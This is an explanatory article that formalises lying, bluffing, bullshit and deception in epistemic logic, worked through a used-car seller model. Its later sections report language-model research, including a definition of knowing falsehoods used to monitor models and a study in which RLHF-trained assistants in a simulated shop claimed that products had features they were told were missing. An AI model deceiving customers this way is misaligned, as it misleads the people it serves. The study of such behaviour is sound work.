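# Lying, Bluffing and Deception as Formulas of Epistemic Logic That Can Be Checked

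## Belief, announcement and what checking a formula means

Epistemic logic deals with what agents, which can be people, robots or programs, know and believe, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. Logicians have used it to write lying, bluffing, withholding, the half-truth and deception as formulas. Such a formula describes what a speaker believes, says and intends, and for deception also what the hearer comes to believe. Philosophers have defined the same acts in prose for far longer. Formulas are attractive because a program can compute whether they are true in a situation, once someone has described that situation as a finite set of possibilities. It is less clear how much of the ordinary notion of a lie the formula captures, and how much a person has to write into the description before the program can run.

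### Augustine's liar and Mahon's four conditions

Almost any analysis of lying starts with Augustine, as van Ditmarsch notes in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), a logician's study of how lies change beliefs. The liar of Augustine's *On Lying*, written around 395, "has one thing in his mind and utters another in words". Whether the words are true does not matter, so someone who utters a truth while thinking it false lies, while someone who passes on a falsehood in good faith is mistaken, and perhaps rash, but does not lie. This definition already has the shape of a formula, one that relates only what the speaker believes and what the speaker says.

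Augustine adds a desire to deceive to the mismatch between mind and words, and he saw that either can occur without the other. In the passage that follows, also available in the Bibliothek der Kirchenväter (an online library of early Christian writings), he compares two speakers. One says something false so as not to deceive, for example because the hearer distrusts him and will believe the opposite. The other says something true so that the hearer will think it false. Augustine asks which of them is more of a liar, and grants that this is not a small question.

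In the modern textbook definition, to lie is to make a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it true. The philosopher James Edwin Mahon sets out this definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) and splits it into four conditions.

The statement condition requires conventional signs, such as speech, Morse code or a nod in answer to a question. A wig or a faked limp may mislead people, but it is not a statement. Neither is silence, unless it stands for a statement by prior agreement. Van Ditmarsch objects, on behalf of computer scientists, that people can lie by doing nothing whenever everyone knows the protocol and they fail to act when they should. He and Mahon disagree less than it seems, because this case is close to the exception Mahon already makes for prior agreement.

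The untruthfulness condition, which comes from Augustine, is that the speaker believes the statement is false. The standard illustration is Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. The prisoner lied, although his statement was true and the guards did not come to believe anything false about where the comrade was.

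The addressee condition requires the speaker to direct the statement at another person. Two men who believe the FBI is tapping their telephone, and who mention a false meeting time to mislead the agents, are not lying to the agents. The last condition, the intention to deceive, requires the speaker to want the addressee to believe that very statement. A statement can still be a lie if nobody believes it.

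Philosophers have attacked all four conditions, and Mahon considers the attack on the last the most important. Many writers think a witness who gives false testimony to stay alive is lying, even without meaning anyone to believe it. Others would loosen the untruthfulness condition to include asserting something one merely does not believe. That change is small in ordinary talk, but in the logic "believes not-φ" and "does not believe φ" are different formulas, and one can be true without the other.

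The logicians adopted only parts of this scheme. Van Ditmarsch keeps the speaker's belief and the announcement, his term for what is said, but leaves out intention. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig keep intention in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (2014). They write I_a φ for "a intends that φ" and C_ab φ for "a communicates φ to b", which covers both the statement and addressee conditions. Both works assume that a message arrives the moment the speaker sends it.

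### States and arrows

All these accounts involve belief. The usual treatment goes back to the logician Jaakko Hintikka, and *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives its standard form. An agent believes φ if φ is true in every situation the agent considers possible.

A Kripke model makes this exact. It consists of a set of states, a set of arrows between states for each agent, and a record of which basic statements, or atoms, are true in each state. An arrow for agent a from state w to state v means that in w, a considers v possible. If someone marks one state as the actual one, the model is "pointed". The truth of a formula at a state w then follows from a few rules:

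- An atom is true at w if the record for w lists it as true.
- ¬φ ("not φ") is true at w if φ is not true there.
- φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ") is true at w if both parts are.
- φ → ψ ("if φ then ψ") is false at w only when φ is true there and ψ is false.
- B_a φ ("a believes φ") is true at w if φ is true at every state that a's arrows reach from w.

Agent a is selling a used car to agent b. Atom g means "the engine is new" and atom s means "the car is sound". Each atom can be true or false, so there are four states.

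| State | g | s | Seller's arrows lead to | Buyer's arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (actual) | true | false | w1 | w2, w3, w4 |
| w2 | true | true | w2 | w2, w3, w4 |
| w3 | false | true | w3 | w2, w3, w4 |
| w4 | false | false | w4 | w2, w3, w4 |

The seller always knows which state she is in. The buyer considers w1 impossible in every state because he assumes that nobody puts a new engine into a bad car, but this car is bad and has a new engine.

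The first formula to evaluate at w1 is B_a ¬s, "the seller believes the car is not sound". Her only arrow from w1 leads back to w1, where s is false. So ¬s is true at w1, and therefore B_a ¬s is true there too.

The formula B_b s means "the buyer believes the car is sound". It is true at w1 only if s is true at every world the buyer's arrows lead to from w1, which are w2, w3 and w4. The atom s is true at w2 and w3 but false at w4, so B_b s is false at w1. B_b ¬s is also false there, because s is true at w2. The buyer therefore has no opinion yet on whether the car is sound.

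The third formula, B_a B_b(g → s), means that the seller believes that the buyer believes that if the engine is new, the car is sound. Her only arrow leads to w1, so the formula is true if B_b(g → s) is true at w1, which requires g → s to be true at w2, w3 and w4. At w2 both g and s are true, so g → s is true. At w3 and w4 g is false, which makes g → s true whatever s is. So B_b(g → s) is true at w1, and B_a B_b(g → s) is true as well. But at w1 g is true and s is false, so g → s is false there. The buyer therefore has a false belief, and the seller knows both that he has it and that it is false.

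The table also shows that the seller believes s at w2 and w3 and ¬s at w4, so she knows whether the car is sound at every state the buyer considers possible. He therefore believes that she knows, which gives him a reason to listen to her.

She is certain of his prejudice because it is the same at all four states. To describe a seller who is unsure what the buyer assumes, the model would need additional states with the same facts but different arrows. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Bob is running late for an interview with Alice and leaves a message asking a friend to warn her. The friend does not hear it in time, but Bob cannot rule out that she did. The model therefore needs two states with the same facts about who is late that differ only in what Alice knows about them.

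Whoever writes such a model also has to decide where the arrows go. Jamroga and Penczek observe in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* that this person usually takes the position of an omniscient outside observer. The buyer could not have drawn this table, because he would have left out the first row.

### Why a lie needs belief and not knowledge

Knowledge follows the same rule as belief, so K_a φ is true when φ is true at every state agent a considers possible. Unlike belief, knowledge requires every state to have an arrow to itself, which means the agent always considers the actual state possible. If K_b p is true, p is therefore true as well.

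A successful lie usually leaves the hearer believing a false proposition p. If the knowledge operator K_b expressed this belief, such a lie would be a contradiction, because p would have to be both false and known. Van Ditmarsch therefore uses belief operators. In the car model, adding an arrow for the buyer from w1 to w1 would remove his false belief, because he would then consider w1 possible, and g → s fails there.

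The speaker needs belief too, at least in general, because Sartre's prisoner is wrong about where his comrade is. The seller's case is simpler because all her arrows are loops, so at every state she believes exactly what she knows. Anything she believes to be false is therefore false, and the car model cannot contain a lie like the prisoner's, which turns out to be true.

Logicians usually require belief to have the properties in a system called KD45, and knowledge to have those in a system called S5. Each property corresponds to a condition on the arrows.

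| Property | Formula | Condition on a's arrows | Belief (KD45) | Knowledge (S5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | B_a φ → ¬B_a ¬φ | At least one arrow leaves every state | yes | yes |
| Positive introspection | B_a φ → B_a B_a φ | If arrows run from w to v and from v to u, one runs from w to u | yes | yes |
| Negative introspection | ¬B_a φ → B_a ¬B_a φ | If arrows run from w to v and from w to u, one runs from v to u | yes | yes |
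| Truth | B_a φ → φ (for knowledge, K_a φ → φ) | Every state has an arrow to itself | no | yes |

Consistency means that an agent does not believe both a statement and its negation. An agent with no arrows from some state would believe everything there, because "true at every state the arrows reach" holds trivially when they reach none. The introspection properties mean that when agents believe something, they believe that they believe it, and when they don't believe something, they believe that they don't. The buyer's arrows meet all three conditions because every state has arrows to exactly w2, w3 and w4. Only w1 lacks an arrow to itself.

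These are strong idealisations, and one is easy to overlook. If v and u are the same state in the condition for negative introspection, then any state that an agent considers possible has an arrow to itself, even if the actual state has none. So for every φ the agent believes "if I believe φ, then φ is true". A KD45 buyer can be wrong about the car, but unlike most real buyers, he cannot suspect that any particular belief of his is wrong, because his beliefs look to him just like knowledge.

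The truth rule for belief introduces another idealisation. If B_a φ and B_a(φ → ψ) are both true, then B_a ψ is true, so agents believe every logical consequence of what they believe. Logicians call this logical omniscience. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge it as a basic difficulty with models of this type and leave it unsolved. Their communication operator follows the same rule, so a speaker who communicates φ also communicates everything φ entails, including consequences that no actual hearer would work out.

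### True here and true everywhere

Working out whether B_a ¬s, B_b s and B_a B_b(g → s) are true at w1 was an example of model checking, which means computing whether a formula is true at a state of a given finite model. B_a ¬s is true at w1 but false at w2. B_b(g → s) is true at all four states, and therefore in the whole model, but only because of how the buyer's arrows run. Validity is a stronger condition. A formula is valid in a class of models if it is true at every state of every model in that class. For example, consistency is valid in the class of models where every agent's arrows meet the KD45 conditions.

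One model is enough to show that a formula is not valid. The car model shows that the principle "whatever an agent believes is true" is not valid, since B_b(g → s) → (g → s) is false at w1. For the seller, B_a φ → φ is true at every state of the model for every φ, but this reflects how well informed she is and does not establish a general law of belief.

Showing that a formula is valid requires a proof, because there are infinitely many models to cover. A short example is a proof about sincerity. Sakama and colleagues call a communication sincere when the speaker believes what she communicates. Suppose a speaker a sincerely communicates both φ and ¬φ to the same hearer. Then B_a φ and B_a ¬φ are both true, which violates consistency. So no speaker can do this for any φ.

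In early attempts to verify computer systems with epistemic logic, researchers wrote the initial conditions as formulas and proved the desired property from them. According to Lomuscio and Penczek (2015), in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic*, this approach attracted little interest, partly because some of the logics are so complex. They credit Halpern and Vardi with suggesting, in *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving* (1991), that model checking might suit epistemic concepts better. Researchers first applied model checking to systems of several agents at the very end of the 1990s. A model with four states can be checked by hand, but how hard a larger model is to check depends on how one describes it.

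A proof can settle whether lying excludes sincerity for all speakers at once, because the question is about the definitions. Model checking can settle whether this seller is lying to this buyer, but the answer can be no better than the table. So far the table holds only the agents' beliefs, so a program could test only one of Mahon's four conditions, untruthfulness. B_a ¬s is true at w1, so the seller would be untruthful if she asserted s there. She has not yet said anything, and the model has no arrows for what she communicates or intends.

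## Lying, bluffing and bullshit as conditions on the speaker

Once the seller says something, one can compare her words with her beliefs. Van Ditmarsch bases his whole classification on this comparison. When agent a announces φ, the announcement is

- truthful if B_a φ is true,
- a lie if B_a ¬φ is true,
- a bluff if neither is true, that is, if ¬B_a φ ∧ ¬B_a ¬φ.

An announcement of φ is truthful if the speaker believes φ, a lie if she believes ¬φ, and a bluff if she believes neither. Every announcement falls into exactly one of these classes, because her beliefs are consistent and so she can't believe both φ and ¬φ.

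Van Ditmarsch considers other definitions of lying and bluffing. A lie could also require that the hearer thinks φ possible (¬B_b ¬φ), or at least that the speaker believes the hearer does. Van Ditmarsch rejects both additions because a speaker may not know whether such a condition holds, and people call her statement a lie anyway. Bluffing could mean not believing what one says (¬B_a φ), which is closer to the dictionary sense of feigning. But B_a ¬φ implies ¬B_a φ, so every lie would be a bluff. He keeps the two separate because people usually think that saying what you believe to be false is worse than, or at least different from, saying what you merely don't believe.

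None of the three conditions requires φ to be true or false. The seller in the car model always knows whether the car is sound, so she can't be mistaken or bluff about it, but other sellers can. Each seller in the next table says "the car is sound" (s), and the engine is new in every case. As KD45 requires, each seller's arrows from any state she considers possible lead to the same states as her arrows from the actual state.

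| Actual state | Seller's arrows lead to | She believes | Her statement is | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w2 (sound) | w2 | s | true | truthful |
| w1 (not sound) | w2 | s | false | truthful, an honest mistake |
| w1 (not sound) | w1 | ¬s | false | lie |
| w2 (sound) | w1 | ¬s | true | lie |
| w1 (not sound) | w1, w2 | neither | false | bluff |
| w2 (sound) | w1, w2 | neither | true | bluff |

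A "truthful" announcement can therefore be false, and van Ditmarsch admits that this stretches ordinary usage. He illustrates such an honest mistake with a riddle. Anne has the number 2 and Bill has 3. Each knows only their own number and that the two numbers are one apart. Anne says she does not know Bill's number, and Bill pretends that he now knows hers. Anne believes him, wrongly concludes that he must have 1, and says that she knows his number. Her statement is false, but it isn't a lie because she believes it.

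The fourth row is the case of Sartre's prisoner. Someone who says p while believing ¬p, and later learns that p was true, might protest that the statement was not really a lie. Van Ditmarsch grants that this protest has some justification, but the statement was a lie under his condition.

Researchers who monitor language models have used the same condition. *Telling FIBS* (2026) defines a "knowing falsehood" as a response containing at least one asserted statement that the model believes to be false, given the preceding text. The definition deliberately does not require deceptive intent or cover misleading truths. It is difficult to apply because it is hard to say in general whether a language model believes something. A Kripke model avoids this difficulty only because the person who builds it specifies what each agent believes by drawing the arrows.

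### Putting knowledge in place of belief

Some formal definitions use knowledge instead. In *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, Caminada (2009) says that speaker a lies if she utters p when K_a ¬p is true, and bullshits if she utters p when neither K_a p nor K_a ¬p is true. A shorter version, *Truth, Lies and BS*, places these formulas in S5, where whatever an agent knows is true. A lie must then be false, so Sartre's prisoner, whose statement was true, did not lie.

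The prisoner now counts as bullshitting, not as honest, because he knows neither that his comrade is elsewhere, which is false, nor that his comrade is in the cemetery, which he does not believe. The seller who makes an honest mistake is also bullshitting, because she cannot know that an unsound car is sound. Of the six sellers in the table, only the well-informed truthful one and the well-informed liar keep their labels, and the other four become bullshitters. The formula is hard to defend as an account of dishonesty, because it puts a sincere but mistaken person in the same class as someone making things up.

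Caminada is uneasy about requiring truth, since nobody can directly check how long a financial crisis will last. He therefore proposes a weaker notion of knowledge, in which a person knows something if she can defend it in a discussion with the arguments she has. Suppose Alex and Bob both say that a bank is close to bankruptcy because of its bad investments. Alex has only the argument about investments and could not answer someone who pointed out that a minister has promised to save the bank. Bob knows about the promise and why the state cannot afford to keep it. On this account, a person lies when she contradicts the arguments she has, whether or not her statement is false. Bullshit becomes a matter of degree, so Alex's claim is more bullshit than Bob's even though they say the same thing.

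Tzouvaras, whose work Sakama and colleagues summarise, also used knowledge. He wrote Uψ for "ψ is uttered" and gave three definitions of lying about ψ:

- L1: (Uψ ∧ ¬Kψ) ∨ (U¬ψ ∧ ¬K¬ψ). The speaker utters something she does not know to be true.
- L2: (Uψ ∧ K¬ψ) ∨ (U¬ψ ∧ Kψ). The speaker utters the opposite of what she knows.
- L3: (Uψ ∨ U¬ψ) ∧ ¬Kψ ∧ ¬K¬ψ. The speaker utters ψ or ¬ψ without knowing which is true.

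A speaker who does not know that what she says is true either knows that it is false or does not know either way, so L1 is equivalent to "L2 or L3". L2 corresponds to Caminada's lie and L3 to his bullshit. An honest mistake counts as a lie under both L1 and L3.

Tzouvaras wanted these definitions for the liar paradox, the puzzle of the speaker who says "I am lying". Let σ be that sentence, and let lying mean L1, so that σ is true exactly when L1σ is. The speaker utters σ and, since U obeys the consistency rule, does not also utter ¬σ. L1σ then reduces to ¬Kσ, so σ is true exactly when she does not know it. If σ were false, she would know σ, and so σ would be true. Therefore σ is true and she does not know it, which is strange but not contradictory.

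Liau, who studied trust between agents, returned to conditions on belief. Again according to Sakama and colleagues, he calls a speaker an intentional liar about ψ if she utters ψ and believes ¬ψ, and an irresponsible liar if she utters ψ and does not believe it. Every intentional liar is also irresponsible, so the wider term covers both van Ditmarsch's lies and his bluffs. A speaker who is never an irresponsible liar is honest. Liau's strictest form of trust requires the hearer to believe both that the speaker is honest about ψ and that ψ is true if she believes it. Honesty alone is not enough, because an honest speaker can be mistaken. In the car model the buyer already believes that the seller is right about the car, so only her honesty is in question.

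### Adding what the speaker intends

For van Ditmarsch, the seller lies at w1 if she says that the car is sound, whatever her intention. Sakama and colleagues also require an intention, and built the logic BIC to express it. Its formulas are built from atoms using ¬, ∧ and three operators: B_a for belief, I_a for intention and C_ab for communication from a to b. The operators can be nested, so I_a B_b σ means that a intends b to believe σ. From here on, σ is the sentence the speaker asserts.

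Each operator has its own arrows. I_a σ is true at a state if σ is true at every state that a's intention arrows reach from there, and these are the states compatible with what she intends. C_ab works in the same way with communication arrows. Belief follows KD45, while intention and communication only need at least one arrow from every state, which means that nobody intends or communicates a contradiction. Further axioms tie the operators together:

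- Agents are right about their own intentions: I_a σ → B_a I_a σ and ¬I_a σ → B_a ¬I_a σ.
- They are right about what they communicate: C_ab σ → B_a C_ab σ and ¬C_ab σ → B_a ¬C_ab σ.
- They communicate only on purpose, and leave things unsaid only on purpose: C_ab σ → I_a C_ab σ and ¬C_ab σ → I_a ¬C_ab σ.

So nobody in BIC makes a slip of the tongue or forgets to mention something. Another oddity, which comes from the arrows, is that every agent always communicates every logical truth to everyone, even when silent, because a logical truth holds at every state.

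Sakama and colleagues define a lie from a to b about σ as

LIE_ab(σ) = C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ.

The speaker communicates σ, believes it is false, and intends the hearer to believe it. This covers all four of Mahon's conditions. Replacing the speaker's belief that σ is false (B_a ¬σ) with the belief that it is true (B_a σ) gives the definition of intentional sincere communication.

To evaluate this formula, the car model needs new states as well as two new sets of arrows. The buyer has no opinion about s at any of the four original states, so B_b s is false at all of them, and I_a B_b s is false at w1 whichever of them the seller's intention arrows lead to. The new states w1′, w2′, w3′ and w4′ represent the situations she would like to bring about. They have the same facts as w1 to w4, and the seller still knows which state she is in. From each of them the buyer's arrows lead only to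 w2′ and w3′, where the car is sound, so he believes s at all four. The seller's intention arrows run from each original state to its primed copy, and from each copy to itself. Her communication arrows run from every state to w2′ and w3′, so she says "the car is sound" everywhere and says nothing about the engine.

C_ab s is true at w1 because s holds at both w2′ and w3′. B_a ¬s is true as before. The intention arrow leads to w1′, where the buyer believes s, so I_a B_b s is true. All three parts hold, so the seller is lying. At w2 she says the same thing with the same intention, but the car is sound there and she knows it, so she is sincere.

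In BIC, a liar also believes that she is lying. If LIE_ab(σ) is true, then so is B_a LIE_ab(σ), because the speaker believes that she communicates σ, that she believes it false, and that she intends the hearer to believe it. If she lies about λ, is sincere about σ and intends the hearer to believe σ, she also lies about λ ∧ σ, because she believes the conjunction false. The reverse does not hold. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who is skilled only at typing but claims to be skilled at both typing and technical writing, and who therefore lies in the whole claim but not in the part about typing.

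### The crime boss and the informant

An FBI agent works undercover in a criminal organisation. The boss finds out, but the agent does not suspect this. The boss tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. Sakama and colleagues take this case from Mahon, who uses it to show that the usual definition of lying is too narrow. The boss says something he believes is false, but he cannot hope to make the agent believe it, because the agent is himself an informant. He can hope only that the agent believes that *he* believes it. The second definition expresses that intention:

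LIE^B_ab(σ) = C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b B_a σ.

Sakama and colleagues call this a lie about truthfulness, as opposed to a lie about truth. Mahon's wider definition covers both kinds. The car seller at w1 tells both kinds, because at w2′ and w3′ she believes that the car is sound, so the intended buyer believes that she believes it. The boss tells only a lie about truthfulness.

The step "he cannot intend it" does not follow from the logic, because BIC has no axiom that prevents people from intending what they believe to be false. In a countermodel with two states, x and y, σ is false at x and true at y, all belief arrows are loops, and all intention and communication arrows lead to y. At x the boss believes that the agent believes ¬σ, but I_a B_b σ is still true because the agent believes σ at y. The formula for a lie about truth then applies to the boss. To prevent this, whoever models the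 case has to draw his intention arrows differently.

An axiom against intending what one believes false, I_a φ → ¬B_a ¬φ, would be too strong, because it would make most ordinary lies impossible. At w1 the seller believes that the buyer does not believe s, because he has no opinion on it yet, so under the axiom she could not intend him to believe it. BIC has no operator for time, so it cannot express the difference between the buyer, who does not believe the seller's sentence yet, and the boss's listener, who will never believe the boss's.

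The two kinds of lie are still related. Theories of speech acts often assume that whoever asserts σ also expresses the belief that σ, which in BIC is C_ab σ → C_ab B_a σ. On that assumption, the boss also communicates "I believe there are no informants". He believes there is one, so by consistency he does not believe there are none, and by negative introspection he believes that he does not believe it. He intends the agent to think that he does. This meets every condition of LIE_ab(B_a σ), which is an ordinary lie about truth, told about the boss's own beliefs.

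### Lies told for the sake of something else

Liars usually want the hearer to draw a conclusion from the lie, and they may not mind whether he believes the lie itself. Sakama and colleagues mention a woman who tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove. She wants him to believe that she cannot talk, and what he believes about her cooking is unimportant. They define a lie about σ with objective φ as

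O-LIE_ab(σ, φ) = I_a B_b φ ∧ ¬B_a B_b φ ∧ B_a B_b(σ → φ) ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ C_ab σ.

The speaker intends the hearer to believe φ and does not believe that he already believes it. She believes that he accepts "if σ, then φ". She then tells him σ, which she believes is false. Her intention concerns only his belief in φ, and she need not believe that φ is false.

For example, suppose that at w4, where the car is unsound and its engine is old, the seller says "the engine is new" (g) instead of praising the car. She intends the buyer to conclude that the car is sound. She believes that he accepts g → s, his prejudice about engines, and that he has no opinion on s, so O-LIE_ab(g, s) is true. If she makes the same remark at w1 with the same purpose, she misleads him with a half-truth but does not lie, because the engine there is new and she knows it.

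If the objective is the asserted sentence itself, the definition reduces to LIE_ab(φ) together with ¬B_a B_b φ. The extra condition means that the speaker has a reason to lie, since she would gain nothing by telling the hearer what he already believes.

### Whether a lie needs an intention to deceive

Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, surveyed the formal definitions and tested them against five criteria drawn from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Four are Mahon's conditions, and the fifth is that a definition must not require the lie to succeed. Among the definitions of lying in modal logic, the family of logics with operators such as B_a and I_a, Heidenreich finds only one that meets all five criteria, the formula for LIE that Sakama and colleagues published in 2010. Heidenreich also accepts a later definition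 by Sakama that uses logic programs. Under this definition, a speaker lies if she reaches her goal by adding statements, at least one of which she believes is false, to what she knows. The statement, the addressee and the intention are only implicit in that framework, but Heidenreich counts them as present.

Heidenreich rejects Caminada's definition because it includes neither an addressee nor an intention. The survey prints the formula with a belief operator, but Caminada's original uses a knowledge operator. The survey therefore overlooks another fault, which is that the original requires a lie to be false, although by the survey's own standard it need not be.

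Heidenreich's verdict on O'Neill is more doubtful. O'Neill defines a lie as C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ, where communication (C_ab σ) includes an intention that the hearer believe the speaker believes σ. Heidenreich criticizes this definition because it does not require the speaker to intend that the hearer believe σ itself. But the crime boss also intends only that the hearer think he believes σ, and Mahon treats that intention as sufficient for a lie. Under Mahon's wider definition, O'Neill's formula includes the right kind of intention and misses only liars who want the hearer to believe σ but do not care whether he thinks they are sincere.

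The criteria are also disputed. Heidenreich requires an intention to deceive to exclude jokes and play-acting, such as an estate agent naming an absurd price for fun. Van Ditmarsch's condition would make that joke a lie. But jokes could also be excluded by counting only serious assertions as communication, and then the speaker's belief would be enough.

The philosopher Thomas Carson holds that people can lie without trying to deceive anyone. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge his view but do not adopt it. As a result, a witness who gives false testimony out of fear, without intending anyone to believe it, does not lie in BIC. Because she believes her testimony is false, she is neither sincere nor bullshitting. Her statement fits none of BIC's classes of statements, although most people would find it easy to classify.

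Van Ditmarsch avoids this gap by leaving intention out of his condition, although his own informal description of a lie includes it. He studies how statements change beliefs, and he compares his choice with theories of belief revision, which describe how a person takes in new information but leave out what made it acceptable. The simpler condition is enough for studying belief change, but as a definition of lying it is reasonable only for someone who agrees with Carson.

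### Bullshit as a missing belief

Sakama and colleagues have the same condition as van Ditmarsch for a speaker without a belief, but they call it bullshit:

BS_ab(σ) = C_ab σ ∧ ¬B_a σ ∧ ¬B_a ¬σ.

The term "bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguishes it from bluffing because a bluff typically conveys something false, while bullshit need not be false. The formula does not include this distinction.

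A speaker can bullshit without intending the hearer to believe what she says. Caminada and Sakama and colleagues both use the example of a financial adviser. An adviser who earns a commission wants the client to believe that a particular product is good. If she knows nothing about the product and praises it anyway, she commits what Sakama and colleagues call intentional bullshit, BS_ab(σ) ∧ I_a B_b σ. An adviser who charges by the hour has no reason to prefer one recommendation to another. She may say "buy shares" or "don't buy shares", as long as she seems to know what she is talking about. Her intention that the client believe she has a view could be written as I_a B_b(B_a σ ∨ B_a ¬σ), but neither definition includes it.

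A speaker cannot bullshit about her own beliefs. If BS_ab(B_a σ) were true, then ¬B_a B_a σ and ¬B_a ¬B_a σ would both be true, so speaker a would have no belief about whether she believes σ. But she either believes σ or does not, and by introspection she believes whichever of these is the case.

- If B_a σ is true, positive introspection gives B_a B_a σ, which contradicts ¬B_a B_a σ.
- If ¬B_a σ is true, negative introspection gives B_a ¬B_a σ, which contradicts ¬B_a ¬B_a σ.

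Both cases are impossible, so BS_ab(B_a σ) is never true. The same argument excludes BS_ab(¬B_a σ).

A seller who has no idea whether the car is sound bullshits if she says "the car is sound". If she says "I believe the car is sound" and intends the buyer to accept that she believes it, she lies, because she believes that she has no such belief. If every assertion also expresses the speaker's belief, she tells the same lie when she says only "the car is sound", and bullshit always contains a false report about oneself. The argument assumes negative introspection, meaning that people who don't believe something believe that they don't, but real people are sometimes unsure what they believe.

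The conjunction of two bullshit statements can also be a lie. Suppose the seller knows that a garage replaced only one of the engine and the gearbox, but she does not know which. She says that the engine is new and that the gearbox is new, intending the buyer to believe both. Each statement is bullshit on its own, but she believes that their conjunction is false, so she has lied about the conjunction.

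When a speaker communicates σ and intends the hearer to believe it, these definitions cover every case:

C_ab σ ∧ I_a B_b σ is equivalent to "intentional sincere communication, or LIE_ab(σ), or intentional bullshit".

The proof considers each case of what the speaker believes. If B_a σ is true, she is sincere. If only B_a ¬σ is true, she lies. If neither is true, she bullshits. Conversely, all three definitions contain C_ab σ and I_a B_b σ. This is van Ditmarsch's classification with an intention added to every class. It does not cover the crime boss or the frightened witness, because neither intends the hearer to believe σ.

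### Indifference to the truth

The formula for BS covers only what a speaker believes, but Frankfurt's account of the bullshitter also concerns why someone speaks. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reprints a passage in which he describes the speaker's motive as "unconcerned with how the things about which he speaks truly are". *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) restates the idea as a condition on what governs an assertion, which is the impression it makes on the audience rather than the evidence for it.

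In the extended car model, the seller says "the car is sound" at every state. At w2 she believes it, so she counts as sincere under the formulas. But she says the same at w1, where she believes the opposite, and nothing she could learn about the car would change her words. On Frankfurt's account, that makes her a good candidate for a bullshitter, even when what she says matches what she believes.

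The formula for BS also covers some speakers who care a great deal about the truth, such as a careful person who offers her best guess as a plain statement without quite believing it. Sakama and colleagues note that the philosopher Gerald Cohen disagrees with Frankfurt and thinks that people who care about the truth can produce bullshit too. They say they follow Frankfurt, but they formalize only his remark that bullshit rests on neither a belief that the statement is true nor a belief that it is false. Heidenreich considers the formula fairly accurate, but describes Frankfurt's notion as a lack of belief from the start and so never tests the formula for indifference to the truth.

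To detect indifference, one has to compare what a speaker says across many situations or statements. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, do this for language models. For each statement they record p, the probability the model gives to the statement being true, and y, which is 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ_p) × √(q(1 − q)).

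Here μ₁ is the average of p over the statements the model claims are true, and μ₀ is the average over those it claims are false. The standard deviation of p is σ_p, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true. The number r is a correlation between belief and claim. It is 1 if the model always claims what it believes and −1 if it always claims the opposite, and in both cases the index is 0. If claims are unrelated to beliefs, r is 0 and the index is 1.

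Honest mistakes and systematic lying both lower the index, because in both cases the speaker's claims depend on her beliefs. This treatment of lying fits Frankfurt better than the formula does, since his liar has to pay attention to the truth to avoid it. But the index describes a whole set of claims and cannot classify a single statement. Suppose a speaker gives three statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and claims that the first two are true and the third is false. Her claim about the second is bullshit by the formula, yet r is about 0.87 and the index only about 0.13. The index is also undefined for the clearest case of indifference, a seller who says "sound" about every car, because μ₀ is then an average over no statements.

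Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. They had two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, help customers in a simulated shop. Each customer asked for a product with a certain feature. The assistant had private information that the cheapest product had the feature, private information that it didn't, or no information either way. The next table gives the share of cases in which Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

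| What the assistant was told | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the assistant believes exactly what it is told, positive claims in the second row are bluffs and those in the third row are lies. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the training reduced the models' commitment to reporting the truth more than it confused them about what was true. That conclusion depends on their measure of belief, which is the probability a model assigns to the first token of its answer to a multiple-choice question. The models are old and small by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence about present systems.

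In a separate test, Liang and colleagues report an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, which would make both models' claims almost independent of their beliefs. But these values do not match the correlations printed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, for which the formula gives 0.52 and 0.87. The numbers would agree if each correlation were printed at ten times its true size. If the correlations are right and the indices wrong, GPT-4o-mini's claims went against its beliefs to a considerable degree, which is closer to lying than to indifference.

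## How a lie changes what the hearer believes

The extended car model needed four extra states, drawn by hand, to represent a buyer who believes the seller, as she intended. Dynamic epistemic logic, which deals with changing beliefs, provides a way to compute such states from the original model and the sentence she says. It treats an announcement as an operator that takes a model and returns a new one. The formula [announcement]ψ means "after the announcement, ψ is true", so checking it requires building the new model and evaluating ψ there.

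### Why deleting states cannot model a lie

The best-known of these operators comes from Jan Plaza's public announcement logic of 1989. A public announcement of φ deletes every state where φ is false, along with the arrows to and from it. In the car model, suppose the actual state is w2, where the car is sound. Announcing s deletes w1 and w4, so the buyer's arrows lead only to w2 and w3, and he correctly believes that the car is sound.

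At w1 the same announcement is false, and it deletes w1 itself. One can then no longer ask what is true there, as Yamada (2026) points out in *Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements*. Plaza's logic handles this case by convention. It counts [truth φ]ψ, "after a true announcement of φ, ψ is true", as true at every state where φ is false. Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, in *On the Logic of Lying*, derive the general fact

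[truth φ]⊥ ↔ ¬φ,

where ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as p ∧ ¬p. So [truth s]B_b s is true at w1, but [truth s]¬B_b s is true there too, and neither formula gives any information about the buyer.

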